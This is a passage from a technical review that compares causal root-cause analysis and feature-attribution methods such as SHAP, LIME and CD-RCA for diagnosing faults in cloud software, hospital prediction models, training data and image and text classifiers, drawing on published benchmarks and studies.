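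Even if upstream rain was the cause, simpler methods also identified it. The z-score gave the same top two variables as CD-RCA, in the same order, although it uses neither the forecast nor the observed outcome. Yokoyama and colleagues fault the z-score because its third-ranked variable was not upstream. Expected integrated gradients gave the same top three variables as CD-RCA in a different order, although its scores would have been the same if the forecasts had been perfect.

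The graph may also be wrong. CD-RCA assumes that no unmeasured variable affects several of the measured ones, but one storm can wet all seven points at once. The researchers learned the graph from the forecasting model's errors on its training data, and those errors may follow a different pattern from its errors on new data.

A more informative test would be to corrupt the readings from one rainfall point and check which method identified it. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they converted body weights from kilograms to pounds in a health survey. With a known fault, the dam data could show whether CD-RCA adds anything to a z-score.

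### Simple scores and causal methods in cloud software

Much more evidence about causal methods comes from cloud software, where engineers want to know which component has slowed down a website. These tests involve system faults rather than a prediction model's errors, so they can't show which method best explains a model error. They do show how well the underlying causal methods work in cases where the true cause is known.

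Many websites consist of microservices, small programs that call one another to handle a request. In *The PetShop Dataset*, Hardt, Orchard and colleagues (2023) built a test around a demonstration pet-adoption website with 41 components. They deliberately caused 68 problems, including memory leaks, overloaded databases and wrong settings, and recorded each component's response time and availability (the share of requests that succeed) every five minutes. Each problem started in one component and affected the main website.

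They compared six methods. Three of them receive the causal graph:

- Traversal looks for a component that is behaving abnormally although its direct causes are normal, and that is connected to the website by an unbroken chain of abnormal components.
- CIRCA fits a linear equation for each variable and looks for values far from what the variable's direct causes predict.
- Counterfactual attribution is the method of Budhathoki and colleagues that CD-RCA extends.

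The other three do not. RCD searches for variables whose relationship to their causes has changed. ε-diagnosis looks for components whose measurements changed significantly when the problem began. The last method ranks the abnormal components by how closely they correlate with the website's performance during the problem.

Hardt and colleagues report how often the true cause was among a method's top three choices for each kind of traffic. Converting their proportions back into numbers of problems gives these totals:

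| Method | Receives the graph | Slow responses (36) | Low availability (32) | All (68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traversal | Yes | 27 | 32 | 59 |
| CIRCA | Yes | 34 | 20 | 54 |
| Correlation | No | 25 | 28 | 53 |
| Counterfactual attribution | Yes | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| RCD | No | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| ε-diagnosis | No | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Traversal did best overall although it fits no equations, so knowing the causal graph seems to have helped more than modelling how each variable depends on its causes. Fitted equations did help with slow responses, where CIRCA found 34 of the 36 causes. Counterfactual attribution did poorly on availability, probably because availability varies too little in normal operation for the method to learn much from it. CD-RCA has a harder task than the methods that are given the graph, because it has to estimate both the graph and the equations.

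Correlation found 53 causes without a causal graph. When Hardt and colleagues counted only each method's first choice, correlation beat all the others, including those that used the graph. They suggest this is because correlations need less data than fitted equations, and because the website is at the end of the causal graph and shares no common cause with another component. Correlation therefore could not have picked an effect of the website's problem as its cause. A prediction error is also at the end of its graph, since nothing in the system depends on it. But a model's inputs often share causes with the outcome, so correlation might do worse at explaining prediction errors.

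All the methods also flagged root causes during normal operation, when nothing was wrong. Most did not consistently perform better on more severe problems, whereas Yokoyama and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the size of the disturbance.

The test used artificial traffic, whereas real users might reload a slow page and make the problem worse. The causal graph was also unusually easy to obtain. *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* (2025) describes how to get it by reversing the record of which service calls which, although the true equations remain unknown. A factory or a hospital seldom has such a record.

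### Results from simulations and real systems

Good results on one data set often fail to carry over to another. RCD and ε-diagnosis had done well on an earlier test website with measurements every second, but Hardt and colleagues had far fewer measurements. Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024) evaluated nine causal discovery methods and 21 root-cause methods in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*. They warn that results on synthetic data may not reflect performance in real systems, and see a lot of room for improvement. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), a thesis that includes this evaluation, still describes the practical effectiveness of causal methods across different settings as "unclear".

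Causal methods look much better in simulations. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* compares its own method, SIREN, with five others. One of these is BIGEN, the method of Nguyen and colleagues that allows for faulty links. The first test used 100 random causal graphs, the second simulated delays in an online shop, and the third simulated delays in a supply chain. The scores measure how close to the top of the list a method puts the true causes, with 100 as a perfect score:

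| Method | Random graphs | Online shop | Supply chain, first choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 85.0 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| BIGEN | 75.7 | 89.4 | 56.8 |
| CIRCA | 73.1 | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| Counterfactual attribution | 58.6 | 92.2 | 77.0 |
| Traversal | 51.4 | 50.4 | 62.8 |
| Z-score | 41.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |

The z-score came last in all three tests, which is the best evidence here that a causal method can beat a simple score by a wide margin. But traversal, which did best on the pet website, came second to last in two of the tests, and counterfactual attribution beat it in all three. The simulations suit methods based on noise terms, because the researchers created each fault by changing a noise term and gave the true graph to every method that needed it. The supply-chain results also varied widely between runs, so the small gap there between BIGEN and the z-score is weak evidence that BIGEN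 is better.

Orchard, Okati and colleagues offer some theoretical support for ranking variables by their outlier scores, but their proof covers only graphs with at most one route between any two variables. The random graphs probably had many routes, which may be one reason the z-score did so badly on them.

The strongest symptom can also mislead in microservices. *DynaCausal* (2025) reports that its causal method ranked the right service first in 77 per cent of cases on one data set, compared with 46 per cent for the best competitor. ART, one of the competitors, assumes that the service with the strongest symptoms is the root cause. The paper attributes ART's weaker results to this assumption, because strong symptoms can come from normal fluctuations or from a fault elsewhere. However, ART also differs in learning without labelled examples of past faults, so the comparison does not isolate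 the effect of the causal model.

*Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda, 2025) shows how to find a shortlist of possible root causes, rather than a single cause, without a known causal graph, even in systems with feedback loops. The shortlist contains the true root causes and any of their direct causes that are in a loop with them. The disturbance has to be strong and spread according to the same linear equations as in normal operation. The method gave encouraging results on simulated data and on real data from biology and cloud computing.

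These benchmarks seldom test faulty measurements, which is their most important gap for prediction errors. When Hardt and colleagues slowed down a component, the slowdown was real, and the components that depended on it had to wait. A faulty sensor changes what the model reads but leaves the rest of the system alone. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) points out that earlier causal methods mainly identify where an anomaly began and do not explain how it occurred. It extends the causal model to cover both measurement errors and changes in the system itself. An engineer needs that distinction to choose between replacing a sensor and repairing a machine, and a test for prediction errors would have to include both kinds of fault.

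## Whether attributions help people find real faults

Benchmarks for root-cause methods seldom corrupt one input while leaving the rest of the system alone, but Lundberg and colleagues did this with hospital data. They had four years of records on 147,000 surgical procedures at two large hospitals. They trained a model on the first year to predict how long procedures would take from 2,185 features, and used the other three years to simulate a deployment. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13, a mistake a programmer could easily make when updating the software that prepares a model's inputs.

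### Monitoring a hospital model

The model's average error did not reveal the swap, because only a small fraction of procedures took place in those rooms. If the two rooms handled 2 per cent of procedures and the swap raised their squared error by half, the overall squared error would rise by only 1 per cent. Counting how often each label appeared would not have revealed the swap either if the rooms were equally busy.

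The researchers also computed SHAP scores for the loss and plotted room 6's score over time. The score was negative at first, meaning that knowing the room made the predictions more accurate. It turned positive when the swap began. Suppose that procedures in room 6 usually take longer than average. The model adds time to any procedure labeled "room 6", but after the swap that label belongs to procedures from room 13, so the extra time makes the prediction worse.

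The plots also showed two problems that the researchers had not introduced. The loss score for general anaesthesia rose sharply soon after the deployment began, because a broken link in one hospital's records system had left the anaesthesia field blank for some procedures. The score for atrial fibrillation, which marks a procedure to treat an irregular heartbeat, drifted from negative to positive over the three years. Those records were correct, but new catheters and specialised staff had made the procedure quicker, and the model's predictions still reflected the old durations.

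This is strong evidence for loss scores, because two of the three problems were real and nobody had noticed them. But the plots alone could not distinguish a blank field from a change in medical practice, so the researchers had to go back to the hospital to find out what had happened. They describe three of a possible 2,185 plots and give no false alarm rate, so it is unclear how many useless leads a hospital would have to follow.

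### Why many cases help

In the running example, five different causes of a single error received the same scores. If the fault persists, averaging the loss scores over many cases can separate some of these causes. The table applies the earlier formula for squared error, assuming that outcomes followed the model's equation exactly before the fault and that the background data come from that period.

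| Lasting fault | Average squared error | Average loss score, input 1 | Average loss score, input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −32 | −18 |
| Sensor 1 reads 2.5 too low | 25 | −7 | −18 |
| Sensor 2 reads 5 too low | 25 | −32 | 7 |
| The outcome record is 5 too high | 25 | −32 | −18 |
| The effect of x₂ rises from 1 to 8/3 | 25 | −32 | −48 |
| The effect of x₂ falls from 1 to −2/3 | 25 | −32 | 12 |

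When a sensor fails, its score rises by 25 and the other sensor's score stays the same, so an engineer who compares the new scores with earlier ones would identify the failed sensor. Sensor 1 still has a negative score after it fails, because its readings are still better than no readings, so the change in a score matters more than its sign.

If the outcome record is wrong, neither input's score changes, which correctly suggests that neither input is at fault. But the scores would be the same if an unmeasured factor always added 5 to the outcome.

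A change in the relationship between an input and the outcome is harder to interpret. If the effect of x₂ falls enough, input 2 gets blame, much as atrial fibrillation did in the hospital. If the effect rises, input 2 gets more credit than before, even though its outdated coefficient causes the whole error. If the heart procedures had become longer instead of shorter, their loss score would probably have improved while the predictions got worse.

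### Faults in the training data

SHAP scores for ordinary predictions can also expose a fault in the data if the model has learned from it. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, using data on adults' incomes. For a tenth of the people earning more than $50,000, they replaced the recorded age with the average age of 38, imitating a common way of filling in missing values. A model trained on such data can learn that an age of exactly 38 signals high income, and the SHAP scores for age then jump at 38.

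The researchers first trained an algorithm to detect the fault from the same information a person would see, a procedure they call SimEvals. They then gave the task to crowd workers, 20 for each type of information. Each worker judged 15 practice examples with feedback and then 15 test examples. Each example shown to the workers covered 1,000 people, whose data and explanations appeared as scatter plots.

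| Information provided | Algorithm, 1 case | Algorithm, 10 cases | Algorithm, 1,000 cases | People, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63.2% | 84.0% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Additive model | 64.8% | 87.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME | 55.2% | 56.9% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Predictions only | 57.5% | 57.4% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The additive model is simple enough that an analyst can plot the effect of each input directly, and it worked about as well as SHAP. People using LIME did no better than guessing. One reason may be that LIME's default bins group age 38 with neighbouring ages, which would hide the jump.

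People who saw SHAP scores were right about two-thirds of the time, even though they had practised on examples of this fault and the algorithm got a perfect score from the same information. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier study in which 11 people explored SHAP and an additive model without being told what to look for. Four of them mentioned the missing values.

LIME did better when people had to say whether increasing a certain input would increase the prediction. Those with LIME were right 69.4 per cent of the time, compared with 41.4 per cent for those with SHAP and 48.6 per cent for those with no explanation. This makes sense because the question is about a slope, which SHAP does not measure.

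Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, found two real faults while predicting whether students would answer questions correctly. One data set repeated a question for every skill it tested, with the same answer each time. Of its 459,208 rows with a skill label, 176,103 were repeats. A feature meant to record a student's accuracy on the ten previous questions could therefore include the answer the model had to predict.

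A simple check exposed this fault without SHAP. The researchers measured how well each feature alone separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The accuracy feature scored 0.965 on the repeated rows but 0.674 on the first copies. Removing the repeated rows made the model less accurate and changed the SHAP ranking, so the original ranking partly reflected the fault.

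The other fault came from the researchers' own code. One feature measured how easy a skill was by the share of correct answers, leaving out the answer to be predicted. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, leaving out a correct answer gives 69/99, or 0.697, and leaving out a wrong one gives 70/99, or 0.707, so the feature reveals whether the answer was correct. The model memorised this pattern in training and then did badly on new students. The feature accounted for 36 per cent of the total SHAP importance.

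The large score was a clue, but it could have seemed reasonable, because a skill's difficulty should affect the answers. The researchers caught the mistake by removing the highest-ranked features, retraining the model and checking whether its predictions got worse. This check failed until they fixed the feature. In the final version, removing SHAP's top features worsened predictions more than removing random ones, but two simpler importance rankings did about as well as SHAP.

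### Confusing a change in predictions with a change in errors

*DriftGuard* (2026), a system for monitoring supply-chain forecasts, compares each input's average SHAP score before and after the forecasts deteriorate. It treats inputs whose scores have risen sharply as "drivers of increased error". But the scores measure how much each input contributes to the forecasts, not to their errors.

Suppose the average of input 2 in the running example rises from 0 to 3 and the outcomes rise with it. The average SHAP score for input 2 also rises by 3, but the model makes no error. Now suppose the inputs stay the same and the effect of input 2 on the outcome rises from 1 to 8/3. The average squared error rises by 25, but the average SHAP scores don't change. Monitoring average SHAP scores can therefore flag a harmless change and miss a harmful one, although it can suggest where to look when a corrupted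 input shifts the forecasts.

*ShapShift* (2026) makes a narrower claim. It attributes a change in a model's average prediction to changes in the distribution of its inputs, for example to explain why a bank's model has started approving more loans. The additional approvals are not necessarily mistakes, though.

Sometimes the outcomes arrive too late to calculate the loss. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) instead proposes training a second model to predict the first model's uncertainty, then running SHAP on the second model. The paper says the result offers a "plausible cause" of any deterioration. This caution is warranted because a model can be confident and wrong, and because the paper's experiment shifts the test data by five standard deviations, much further than most real data would move.

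### Slow computing jobs and faulty programs

In *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning*, Sharma, Mirzan and colleagues (2020) tested whether SHAP could identify a changed setting that affected how long a computing job took. They followed the approach of Griffon, a Microsoft system for explaining unusual running times. They computed SHAP scores for two runs, subtracted one set from the other, and blamed the input whose score changed most. Their data came from database queries that ran repeatedly with different settings for memory, indexing and disk access.

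One test compared pairs of recorded runs that differed in a single setting. In another, a setting in the model's input was changed by hand. The study also tried TreeInterpreter, a simpler method that follows one path through each decision tree instead of averaging over many orderings of the inputs.

| Test | SHAP, first choice | TreeInterpreter, first choice | SHAP, top three | TreeInterpreter, top three |
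|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 64% | 76% | 88% | 96% |
| Settings changed by hand | 61% | 82% | 86% | 97% |

SHAP usually put the right setting on a shortlist, but the simpler method did better and was about 60 times faster. Neither method was necessary in this test, because only one setting differed and comparing the two sets of inputs could have found it every time.

SHAP can fail to single out the input that changed because it also divides the effect of an interaction among the inputs involved. Suppose a model predicts x₁ × x₂, and the inputs are independent and both average 0. Raising x₁ from 1 to 2 while x₂ stays at 3 raises the prediction from 3 to 6. SHAP splits each prediction equally between the two inputs, so both scores rise by 1.5 even though x₂ did not change.

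The test also deals with differences between predictions, not prediction errors. If a job runs slowly because of something missing from the model's inputs, the model can make the same prediction for the slow run and a normal one. All the differences in SHAP scores would then be zero.

Explaining a prediction is more useful for diagnosis when the model's task is to detect faults. *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies SHAP to a model that detects faults in neural-network programs. For seven real faults in the networks' layers, SHAP scores ranked the true cause first in four cases and in the top five in six. This is encouraging, but four out of seven is compatible with a true rate of first-place rankings from about 18 to 90 per cent.

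### Explaining individual mistakes in text

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) examined the mistakes of a language model trained to detect toxic comments. Out of 4,000 test comments, the model wrongly flagged 118 and missed 120. In some of the wrongly flagged comments, SHAP gave a large score to a single word, such as a swear word or a political term. They conclude that the model relies too heavily on such words and misses hostility expressed indirectly.

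This hypothesis is reasonable, but the scores do not establish it. SHAP also gave large scores to a few insulting words in comments that the model flagged correctly, so the pattern is not specific to mistakes. The evidence is selected examples, with no count of how often each pattern occurred. A stronger test would replace the suspected words with neutral ones and check whether the predictions changed.

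Some of the mistakes may also come from the labels. The data set gives each comment a toxicity score, and the researchers counted a comment as toxic if its score was at least 0.5. The model would be counted as wrong if it flagged a comment with a score of 0.49, and the SHAP scores for the comment's words couldn't show that the error came from the cut-off.

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) similarly uses SHAP to find the words that misled models trained to detect phishing emails. One model was confident that more than 9,800 emails labelled legitimate were spam, and the researchers treat those labels as mistakes. They found these emails by comparing predictions with labels. SHAP then showed which words had influenced the model, but someone still had to decide whether the model or the label was right.

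### Studies with image classifiers

Between 2020 and 2022, several studies tested whether attributions helped people find faults in image classifiers. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. It learned to rely on the backgrounds, and classified pictures of the backgrounds alone with 97 per cent accuracy.

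LIME, Kernel SHAP and most of the other methods gave considerable weight to the background. The researchers compared each map of scores with an ideal map that put all the weight there, using a similarity measure on which identical images score 1. LIME scored 0.59 and Kernel SHAP 0.58. Both methods therefore picked up the fault, but the researchers already knew to look in the background.

They also swapped the labels of a tenth of the training images. The explanation for an image looked much the same whether the model had trained on its correct label or the wrong one, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 across all the methods. Attribution methods score parts of the image, so they cannot score its label.

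In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers and rated from 1 to 5 whether a company should sell each model. They saw each model's predictions together with gradient-based maps, not LIME or SHAP. They rejected models with wrong training labels or damaged weights, mainly because they could see the predictions were wrong. For the model that relied on backgrounds, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 with the three types of map, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model. The maps made people suspicious of the model that relied on backgrounds, but many did not reject it.

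In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) then tested attributions on faults that people had not heard about in advance. The researchers trained models to associate one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. This study also used gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, rather than LIME or SHAP.

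The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image. For hand X-rays, their similarity to a map marking only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. But the maps for a normal model, which did not rely on the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a highlighted tag is only weak evidence that a model relies on it. When the tag was missing from the image, the maps did not clearly show that the model relied on it. The methods did poorly on the blurred background throughout.

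The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, and warned only some of them about possible faults. People who saw gradient maps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, whether or not they had been warned, compared with 4 for people who saw no explanation. The only group with a median below 3 had been warned and had also seen scores for concepts the researchers chose in advance.

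Explanations can also make people worse at understanding a model's mistakes. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed crowd workers images that a classifier had mislabelled. The workers knew the correct label and had to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options. Some also saw maps of the regions that had influenced the classifier, again made with methods other than LIME and SHAP. Across two experiments with 150 workers, the maps reduced accuracy from 81 to 73 per cent in one and from 73 to 63 per cent in the other.

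The second experiment showed the same images in both conditions, with a separate group of workers for each. The maps lowered accuracy most when the classifier had confused similar-looking objects (from 84 to 66 per cent) and when the background or scene had probably misled it (from 59 to 41 per cent). When the objects looked alike, people could often guess the classifier's wrong label from the whole image, and a map that hid part of it may have removed useful clues. However, the workers saw five maps at once, so we can't tell from the study whether a single good map would have helped. The study also tested only whether people could guess the classifier's answer, not whether they could find out why it was wrong.

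More recent results are also mixed. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) reports that non-experts were modestly better at judging whether a prediction was correct with its method, which uses important features to choose similar cases to show people, than with the alternative. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that explanations sometimes improve people's decisions, but can also make them rely on an AI system whether or not it is right, and that people may feel they understand more than they do. The retail study described earlier could not rule out this false sense of understanding.

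### A test inside a language model

Agreement between attribution methods is also weak evidence that they have found a cause. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) compared SHAP scores with direct interventions on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The study tested whether high scores go to the features that affect the model's outputs, but it did not examine the model's errors.

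The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into separate features. They trained small classifiers to predict whether a film review was positive from these features, and used SHAP to explain the classifiers. Then they changed the features inside the language model one at a time and measured how each change affected the relative probability the model gave to the words "wonderful" and "awful".

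Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP score correlated with the size of the intervention's effect at only about 0.26 for one classifier and 0.28 for the other. The sign of the score did not reliably predict the direction of the effect. For the nonlinear classifier, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed much better with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80). Some of the mismatch between scores and effects may arise because SHAP explained the classifiers, while the interventions changed the language model itself.

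The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP distinguished the changed features from the others with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, the score was only 0.520. Attribution may have similar trouble when missing information causes a prediction error.

### When attribution can locate a fault

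Attribution can locate a fault only if the fault affects something that receives a score. The swapped room labels, blank anaesthesia field, filled-in ages and misleading backgrounds were all part of the models' inputs, but wrong training labels were not. A broken record can still be easy to find if it has its own column, as the anaesthesia field did, because a blank value is then an input too.

Whether to explain the model's predictions or its loss depends on when the fault arose. If the fault was already in the training data, the model may have learned it, and scores for ordinary predictions can reveal it without any observed outcomes. If an input goes wrong after training, the model stays the same and the analyst usually needs scores for the loss. This is why the change of units in the health survey described earlier showed up more clearly in the loss scores.

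The analyst also needs enough cases and something to compare them with, such as an earlier period or a clean data set. With SHAP scores for a single case, the SimEvals algorithm detected the missing-values fault only 63.2 per cent of the time. Attributions can fail even with many cases, and Sarpong and Commey trace many attribution failures to choices that researchers leave unstated, such as the baseline. A monitoring plot should therefore use the same background data throughout, because a change in the background could look like a change in the model's performance.

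After using the scores to identify a suspect input, the analyst can correct it and measure the error again. In the hospital, exchanging the labels of rooms 6 and 13 would restore the model's accuracy and confirm that the labels mattered. But the exchange would also restore accuracy if the records were right and the surgical teams had really switched rooms. Someone has to find out where the operations took place to determine whether the records were wrong.
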